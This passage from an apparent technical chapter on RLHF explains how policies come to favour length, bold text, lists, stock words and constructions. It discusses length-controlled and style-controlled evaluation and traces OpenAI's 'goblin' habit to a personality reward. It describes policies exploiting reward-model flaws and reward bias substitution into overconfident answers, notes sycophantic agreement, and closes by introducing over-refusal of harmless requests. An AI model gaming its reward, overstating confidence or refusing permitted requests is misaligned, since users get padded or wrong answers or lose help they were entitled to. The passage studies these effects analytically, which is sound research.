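| Human preference between the current and best earlier version | No further improvement | People prefer the earlier version by more than chance would explain |
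| Length, confidence and agreement with the user | Steady drift with no gain in human preference | Drift past a limit set before the run |
| Benchmarks that training rarely moves | A drop larger than the usual noise | A drop of 10 to 20 points |

The last row is mostly for catching bugs. Lambert says scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU hardly change in a healthy run but can fall by 10 to 20 points when something is badly broken. A sudden jump in KL divergence can also indicate a bug. He lists signs that are easy to spot by reading the output: repeated text, switches between languages, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

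Small changes in score need more care because results vary between runs of the same evaluation. Lambert reports that when the OLMo 3 team repeated its evaluations, the standard deviation was 0.22 points for MMLU and 1.48 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A one-point drop is therefore worth investigating on MMLU but means very little on GPQA. Human comparisons are noisier. If people have no real preference between two versions, the newer one's win rate over 400 independent comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A win rate of 48% is therefore no reason to stop training, but 45% or lower probably is.

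DPO runs need the same checks, starting well before the end of the first pass through the data. The developer has to generate responses and have someone judge them, because the loss can keep improving after quality has begun to fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing any finished system before release with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

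## Why answers get longer, and how to correct it

Models usually write longer answers after RLHF, because a slight preference for length in the comparisons grows stronger in the reward model and again in the policy. Some of the extra length is useful, though, so a correction that only shortens answers can make them worse.

### How a slight preference grows

Preference data can favor longer responses only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, the preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2.

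The classic study of how RLHF makes answers longer is *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used PPO to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters against each reward model. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 synthetic pairs, for which a model wrote one response under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for bad ones.

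| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing the average reward before and after PPO within each range. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement came from answers moving into longer ranges. The 2% figure is uncertain because the two models' answers hardly overlapped in length. When the researchers tripled the KL coefficient to keep the policy closer to its starting point, the share rose to 15%, which is still small. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already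 near the length limit before PPO and couldn't grow much.

It is surprising that a 56% preference led to a correlation of 0.72. Singhal and colleagues looked at how confidently the reward models ranked their training pairs. For most pairs the two scores were nearly equal, meaning the models had learned little from them. Where the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. The models seem to have learned to favour longer answers from a small number of easy pairs, then applied that rule everywhere. Optimisation exaggerates the rule further, as in the earlier example of long and short answers.

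Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and trained the policy on length alone. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models preferred the resulting answers to those from the SFT model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. Ordinary PPO with a learned reward model got 58%, 58% and 63%.

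The annotators don't seem to have simply preferred long answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Dropping the KL penalty from length-only training also removed most of its gain on these two datasets. The researchers guess that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, the length-only policy did improve a little, and the learned reward models added almost nothing to that improvement.

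DPO has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. Park and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries, and the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. In DPO, β log(π/π_ref) serves as the score. This score had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the trained policy's responses. The bias appeared only when the policy wrote answers longer than any in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues later found that length explained much more of the score for a 1-billion-parameter model than for larger ones, and more under tight KL limits than under loose ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or one held close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature available.

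Newer kinds of reward can favour length for other reasons. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study of GRPO with written rubrics, in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that required an answer to contain something. Longer answers met more of them. Judges who didn't see the rubric rated the trained model above its starting point only for completeness, and below it for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single training run, but the same thing could plausibly happen with almost any checklist.

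### When a longer answer is better

People do sometimes want longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that how much length people want depends on the question. A user who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" probably wants a fairly full explanation, while one who asks what makes garlic taste hot wants only the answer. A correction that treats both requests alike will remove information from the answer to the first.

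Researchers divided WebGPT's pairs of answers into a "length-sensitive" group, where people had preferred the longer answer, and a "length-neutral" group. An ordinary reward model got 19% of the first group wrong and 64% of the second. After the researchers balanced the training data by length, the error rates were 44% and 37%.

The jump from 19% to 44% is partly a result of how the test was designed. The researchers defined the groups by which answer won, so a reward model that stops relying on length is bound to do worse on the first group and better on the second. Overall accuracy, which is more informative, fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with balanced data, and to 57.9% with ODIN, a method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Those losses are modest, but an ordinary reward model on this dataset is only 12 points better than guessing.

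Longer answers often contain more information, but some of their length is padding. A correction should remove only the padding, which can't be identified by counting tokens.

### Comparing answers at equal length

Raw win rates can't show whether a policy has improved or has only become wordier. The direct remedy is to compare answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did by grouping answers into 20-token ranges. This requires enough answers of each length from both models, which may not be available if the policy's answers have doubled in length.

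The alternative is to estimate statistically what the result would have been if the answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 requests. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The original win rate was very easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

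Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model's answer wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ).

Here θ is the model's general quality relative to the baseline. Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function makes the effect level off, so an answer ten times too long counts for little more than one three times too long. γₓ is the difficulty of request x, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects this model. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probability over all the requests to get the length-controlled win rate.

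Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answer to a request of average difficulty (γₓ = 0) is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model looked better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

With this control, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same concise and detailed prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote relatively short answers, saw its win rate rise from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were mainly open ones trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been benefiting from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

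The regression can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues took a weak set of GPT-4 answers and cut each one down to a few characters unless it was already good and about as long as the baseline's. The shortened answers all lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Its raw win rate was 3.7%, but its controlled win rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on entries that hadn't been manipulated.

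More fundamentally, the regression can't distinguish padding from content. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more, the regression attributes that advantage to length and the control removes it. The control also doesn't remove the effect of length completely. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the length a model was told to write moved its controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. I think the controlled win rate guards well against inflated scores, but it's a poor guide to how long answers should be.

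### Corrections and what they cost

The simplest correction is to subtract a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues tried this, as well as tripling the KL coefficient and leaving overlong answers out of the updates. In most runs, answers were shorter than with ordinary PPO, but they were always longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. The length penalty worked on only one of the three datasets, RLCD; on the other two, training with it failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to ordinary PPO's only 44% of the time.

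For DPO, Park and colleagues derived a matching penalty. They replaced the reward r with r − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens, and repeated the usual derivation. This adds one term inside σ in the DPO loss:

α(|chosen| − |rejected|).

With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the quantity inside σ, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the longer answer. If labellers choose the longer answer 73% of the time, length alone accounts for their choices and the policy doesn't need to change. If they choose a shorter answer, the penalty makes the update larger.

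The length penalty worked well on the Anthropic dialogues. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The penalised run improved steadily for two passes and ended with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The results on the summaries are less clear. Park and colleagues describe a slight, statistically insignificant drop in win rate, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate from the same results that at β = 0.05 it fell from about 56% to 45%, which they consider significant. Rafailov and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation and might make it worse.

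Balancing the data attacks the problem earlier. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The results were erratic:

- **WebGPT:** the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, and PPO against it failed.
- **Stack:** accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the policy's answers were shorter than the SFT model's and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time.
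- **RLCD:** the correlation between reward and length hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

A third approach splits the reward model into two parts. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained a main part to learn what people value and a second part to learn the length bias. ODIN trains two output heads on one network, one to give scores that correlate with length and the other to give scores that don't. It then uses only the second head for reinforcement learning.

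Bu and colleagues kept both heads and added a third, which reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y).

This reward model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, at 63.2%, and its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. The researchers then trained a policy against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers. Answers from the policy trained against the ordinary reward model averaged 261 tokens and served as the baseline.

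| Correction | Average length (tokens) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The policy that kept the most length performed best. That supports their argument, though GPT-4o may also favour long answers, and each row is a single training run. The original experiments, which compared policies at matched lengths, were more favourable to ODIN.

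Developers can also train the reward model on generated pairs designed so that an answer's content and verbosity vary independently. Kim, Oh and Lee created such pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*.

The easiest option is to leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it, which raised RewardBench results by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Lamparth and colleagues retested the method on five reward models, using each to choose the best of 64 answers (best-of-n selection). Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and its sign flipped for three of the models. Best-of-n selection only compares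 answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was the wrong measure. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the answers chosen by one of the five models, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

A correction can succeed completely at shortening answers and still do harm, because the policy can stop exploiting one flaw in the reward and start exploiting another that is correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

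The demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been post-trained. GRPO training ran for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with four answers per prompt, β = 0.02 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. A length penalty subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs per setting.

To measure confidence, they asked the model factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last row of the table gives the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

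| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (free-form) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

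RLHF without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the λ = 8 runs a success.

The loss of accuracy accounts for most of this. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, stated confidence rose by only 4 points while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15, though the runs varied a lot (the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%). The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at the edge of statistical significance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. A penalty that only undoes the growth in length may be much safer than one that goes further, but four runs per setting are too few to settle that.

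Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models score confident wording higher, and that hedges are among the first things cut when an answer has to be short. They didn't test this directly or check whether the model refused more often, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

The proof shows why testing the reward model wouldn't have caught the problem. As a simplified case, suppose the reward gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. Under the reference model, both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and β = 1. Each feature's average then rises by its covariance with the reward.

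If length and confidence are uncorrelated in the reference model's answers, confidence rises by 1 whether or not the developer removes the reward for length. If their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedges, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the original reward and by 1 under the corrected one. The correction doubles the shift towards confidence, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged, because the reward for length had also rewarded hedges.

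Only the reference model differs between the two cases. The reward model and the fixed test responses are the same, so every score computed from them is the same too. The full theorem constructs four reference models for which the same correction, with the same test results, leads to four different outcomes: a clean success, a gain in quality with a new bias, a new bias with no gain in quality, and a loss of quality with no new bias. Knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't distinguish these outcomes. Measuring the policies trained before and after the correction would, but only for the traits the developer thought to measure.

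Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of those comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. For another twelve, researchers reported better policies but didn't track enough other traits. For the remaining thirteen, they didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the researchers who published the 30 corrections had measured the trained policy's confidence.

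Agreement with the user could also vary with length, so a length penalty might encourage it. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. In the GRPO runs, though, there was no significant change in how often the model abandoned correct answers under pressure.

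Besides trying a corrected reward model on at least two policies and tracking several traits, Lamparth and colleagues advise these checks:

- Measure the correlation with length among answers to the same prompt, not only across the whole dataset.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction. If it halves, the policy behaves as if β had doubled, and some of the apparent effect is just weaker optimisation.
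- If quality falls, try the correction at partial strength. An improvement at some lower strength means the full correction overshot. If no strength helps, the correction is removing useful information.
- Judge real quality by a standard that is independent of the reward.

### Long reasoning from checkable tasks

The long reasoning that many current models write before they answer has a different cause. In RLVR, a program checks the result, so human preferences for detail don't affect the reward. Training reinforces longer reasoning when it leads to more correct results. Studies that Lamparth and colleagues review found that reasoning gets longer during this training, with more exploratory behaviour, such as backtracking and trying alternatives, and more expressions of uncertainty. Penalising length throughout training worsened performance and could make the reasoning collapse. Developers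 should therefore count the tokens in the reasoning and the final answer separately, and correct for length bias only in the answer.

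## Formatting, stock phrases and verbal habits

Bold type and lists can help an answer win a comparison even against an answer with the same wording. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs for each feature by taking chatbot answers that had it and removing only that feature. They then had AI judges and reward models choose between the two versions. A judge or reward model with no preference for formatting would choose the formatted version about half the time. The table gives the actual rates, counting a tie as half a win.

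| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% |

OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data meant to remove other biases. Its preference for bold shrank, but its preference for lists grew.

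People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 votes from Arena, winning answers had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks than losing ones. They were also longer (192 words against 160), which left more room for lists, so the votes don't show how much the formatting itself mattered. Emojis and links didn't help answers win with people, but GPT-4 favoured both. A policy that overuses emojis may well have learned to do so from an AI judge.

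Some of the appeal of formatting is legitimate, since numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph. But formatting can outweigh content. In one example, two answers gave the same correct length for a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred it instead. The bias was weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings drew attention away from format. If so, they would be a simple precaution.

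### How little biased data it takes

To see how a reward model comes to favor formatting, the researchers took answer pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those containing the feature being tested, such as bold or lists, and trained on the rest. The resulting reward model scored the answer with bold higher in 57.5% of test pairs and the answer with a list higher in 51%. The researchers then added a few training pairs that differed only in the feature, always marking the formatted answer as preferred.

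When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose bold text 88% of the time and lists 77.5% of the time. It still chose lists 71.5% of the time when the added pairs made up only 0.14%, which is at most about 100 pairs, since the original set had no more than 71,600. The test used 200 pairs, so the standard error is about 3.5 points, far too small to explain these increases.

The two responses in an ordinary pair differ in hundreds of ways, any of which might explain the choice between them. In the added pairs, the responses differed in only one feature, so the reward model could fit those pairs only by scoring that feature higher, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted that preference.

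Zhang and colleagues next trained a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters against a reward model that had both biases. They used one round of DPO on the SFT model's answers, three rounds of DPO with fresh answers each time, and PPO.

| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27% | 10% | 77% |
| DPO, one round | 4% | 45% | 21% | 79% |
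| DPO, three rounds | 27% | 56% | 33% | 81% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% | 29% | 74% |

The bias toward bold text developed much faster with the two methods that kept sampling from the current policy, although one-round and three-round DPO used the same number of reward-model queries. The win rate tripled at best, while mathematics scores rose or fell by only a few points. The win rate isn't adjusted for formatting, so some of the gain may come from bold type and lists.

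Part of the rise in formatting would probably have happened anyway. In a separate DPO experiment that started from Meta's finished Llama 3 model, even the reward model trained without formatted answers made bold and lists more common. Best-of-n also made them more common, without any training. With the doubly biased reward model, the share of answers with bold rose from 43% to 52% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57% to 64%.

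Deleting every pair containing bold or lists removed 57% of the training data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71% to 64%. Adapting ODIN's two-output design to make the scores uncorrelated with bold words and list items, instead of length, worked better. The corrected reward model chose the answer with bold 50.5% of the time and the answer with lists 53% of the time, and its accuracy stayed within about a point of the original or improved.

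That result depended on a small change to the training procedure. Fewer than 2% of responses contained bold, so most training batches had none and the correlation was unstable. The researchers grouped the pairs with bold together and skipped the correlation term everywhere else. Without this step, correcting for bold lowered the score on ordinary chat comparisons by 14 points. They tested the corrected reward model on benchmarks and existing models' answers. They didn't train a policy against it, so the bias could still have moved to another feature.

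### Style control on a leaderboard

Developers also need to know whether a model's high ranking comes from its formatting. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, added a correction that August. Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for differences in style:

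P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄).

In this formula, s is a model's strength, and the four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates each γ from the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by s alone. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers divided by their combined length, so the same gap produces a larger ratio when the answers are short. A gap of 20 tokens gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

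Length had a far larger effect than the formatting terms. With both included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

Those models are now old, but the method has spread. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's method to emotional tone. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to the statistical model without style controls, because style affected votes differently there. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added terms in May 2026 for two more biases, towards the answer on the left and towards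 models from the same company as the earlier turns of the conversation.

Style still predicts votes moderately well in more recent data. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u fitted a regression to 98,000 battles using only 11 features of style and tone. Given one battle that an answer won and one that an answer lost, the regression would rank the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

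Style control, like the length-controlled win rate, can remove credit for useful content. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better.

### Overused words

Readers noticed soon after ChatGPT's release that it used certain words very often. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had suddenly become common in scientific abstracts. Almost all were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. Juzek and Ward suggested that hurried raters might treat such words as a sign of quality, because spotting a word is quicker than judging the content.

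In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the source of the overuse by having two 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and Meta's post-trained model, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "underscore" 4 times per million words, and the post-trained model used it 125 times. For "nuanced", the rates were 0.6 and 51. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

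The base model wrote 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means one or two uses, and the reported 8,343% increase for "nuanced" is very imprecise. "Radar" also appears near the top of the list, because several abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model stayed on the subject. But a few oddities like these can't explain the overall pattern.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They had the post-trained model write many versions of 50 abstracts, removed versions containing the 21 notorious words, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the newly identified words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the words.

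The evidence for this preference is weaker than p < 0.01 suggests, because that test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second model in the paper, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gives an estimate of 52.4%, but the reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split is within the margin of error. People chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most.

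Preference training could amplify even a slight preference. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score lead of about 0.1, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6. An 84-fold rise, as with "nuanced", would need a β closer to 0.02. Such amplification is plausible, but the study doesn't show that it caused the overuse of these words. The gap between the two Llama models also includes the effect of SFT, which Juzek and Ward set aside because they knew of no evidence that it causes overuse.

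There is now a clear case where it does. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B to "pick a word" about 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never answered "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO cut it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%, so preference training reduced a habit that SFT had introduced. (Some of the change at SFT comes from the model learning to answer the question at all.)

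"Serendipity" appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. One possible source is a made-up tool in the data that returns random words and returned "serendipity" most often. Nobody rated the word highly, so the model may have picked it up simply because it was in the examples.

### Set constructions and punctuation

Some habits involve whole sentence patterns. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which rejects one idea before stating another. Five current commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1, used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. These ratios are rough because the human baseline contained only 38 examples and came from different prompts.

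The pattern is useful when someone might believe X. Peng and colleagues had a language model label 307 uses by whether the context called for the correction, then reviewed the labels. Of these uses, 1.3% were wrong or misleading and 52.8% were unnecessary, either because nobody had suggested X or because the answer had already dealt with it. Two human annotators independently labelled 100 cases and agreed on 77.

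The researchers also compared each original with a version that put Y first and X second. Among pairs that a separate model had rated equal in quality, three reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original higher in 73–78% of comparisons that weren't ties. ArmoRM showed almost no preference, and InternLM2 favored the reordered version. Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as a judge, also tended to choose the original over a version with X deleted, by the same margin whether or not the correction was needed. In one case where the correction was needless, it described the original as "slightly odd logically" but still chose it for its smooth, passionate tone.

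The training data don't confirm that these tastes explain the habit, though they look like a good explanation. In both open models with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the construction became more common from SFT to DPO. It appeared in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers in OLMo 2's. After adjusting for length and the share of Chinese text, the researchers found no detectable preference for it in either dataset. Longer answers have more room for any construction, so the preference for length may be enough to explain the difference in counts.

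SFT also appeared to increase the construction in all five model families tested, though for OLMo 2 the effect reversed when the researchers excluded answers that had been cut off. The open models used it far less than the commercial ones, and mostly less than people do. These open recipes probably lack whatever made the habit so strong in commercial models.

Post-training can also reduce a habit, such as the use of em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had models write ten essays and counted the em dashes. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.49 per 1,000 words as a base model to none after post-training, although the base model's rate came from only four dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words and the later GPT-5.4 only 1.43, compared with an average of 3.23 in eight human essays. When told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

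Freeburg suggests that models pick up the dash from web text written in Markdown, a formatting language that uses dashes as dividers, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. The large differences between developers' models support the claim about post-training. Freeburg acknowledges that the claim about Markdown is hard to test, because the theory can explain either a high or a low rate of dashes.

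### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. It is the best-documented diagnosis of a verbal habit, and OpenAI had access to its own rewards and training data.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few answers asked the team to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very alarmed, since a single use of the word in an answer does no harm.

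Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators looked at where they were occurring. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", was instructed to use playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone might have explained the concentration, but not why goblins had increased from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

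OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward was trained on human comparisons. The reward could have come from a reward model fitted to people's choices or from a language model applying a written description of the personality. The case shows how a reward can spread a habit nobody asked for, but it isn't evidence that human raters like answers that mention goblins.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This spread isn't surprising, because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt.

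Training on the model's outputs could then carry the habit into later models. Reinforcement learning made mentions of goblins more common in the outputs, and some of those outputs became SFT examples. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from this reuse and how much came directly from reinforcement learning.

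OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once users could no longer select Nerdy. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered Nerdy. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning them. The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and users can delete the instruction to let the habit return.

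### Tracing a habit to its source

The same approach works for any word, construction or kind of formatting, if the developer has kept the intermediate models and can use the reward to score new text.

1. **Count candidate features at every checkpoint.** Complaints from users supply some candidates, and comparing word frequencies between the base and final models supplies others. Use the same prompts at each stage, and record both the share of answers with the feature and its rate per 1,000 words, since longer answers contain more of everything. Check whether cut-off answers change the result. If the feature first appears after SFT, search the SFT data before blaming the reward.
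2. **Compare rewards for matched outputs.** Start with outputs for the same prompt, some with the feature and some without, and compare their scores under each reward separately. Those outputs will also differ in other ways, so follow up with edited pairs that differ only in the feature. For a word or construction with a proper use, include contexts where it belongs and contexts where it doesn't. A good reward should favour it only in the first.
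3. **Test transfer to other prompts.** Measure the feature during training on prompts where the suspect reward never applies. If it rises there too, turning off the setting that triggered it won't be enough, and the developer also has to look for it in any model outputs saved for later training.

These steps can identify a likely cause, but confirming it takes another training run. Peng and colleagues propose keeping the starting model, prompts and amount of training fixed, editing only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and repeating the run with several random seeds.

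## Refusals, needed and needless

Developers want a model to refuse some requests, such as a request for help planning a bank robbery. The same training also produces over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A low rate of over-refusal therefore means little unless you also know how often the model complies with harmful requests, and vice versa.

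### How a model learns to refuse

The training prompts have to include some that the model should decline, and someone has to mark declining as the better response. SFT can supply refusals as example answers. In preference data, the labelling instructions strongly affect whether labellers choose a refusal. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, had little reason to do so because their instructions put helpfulness first.

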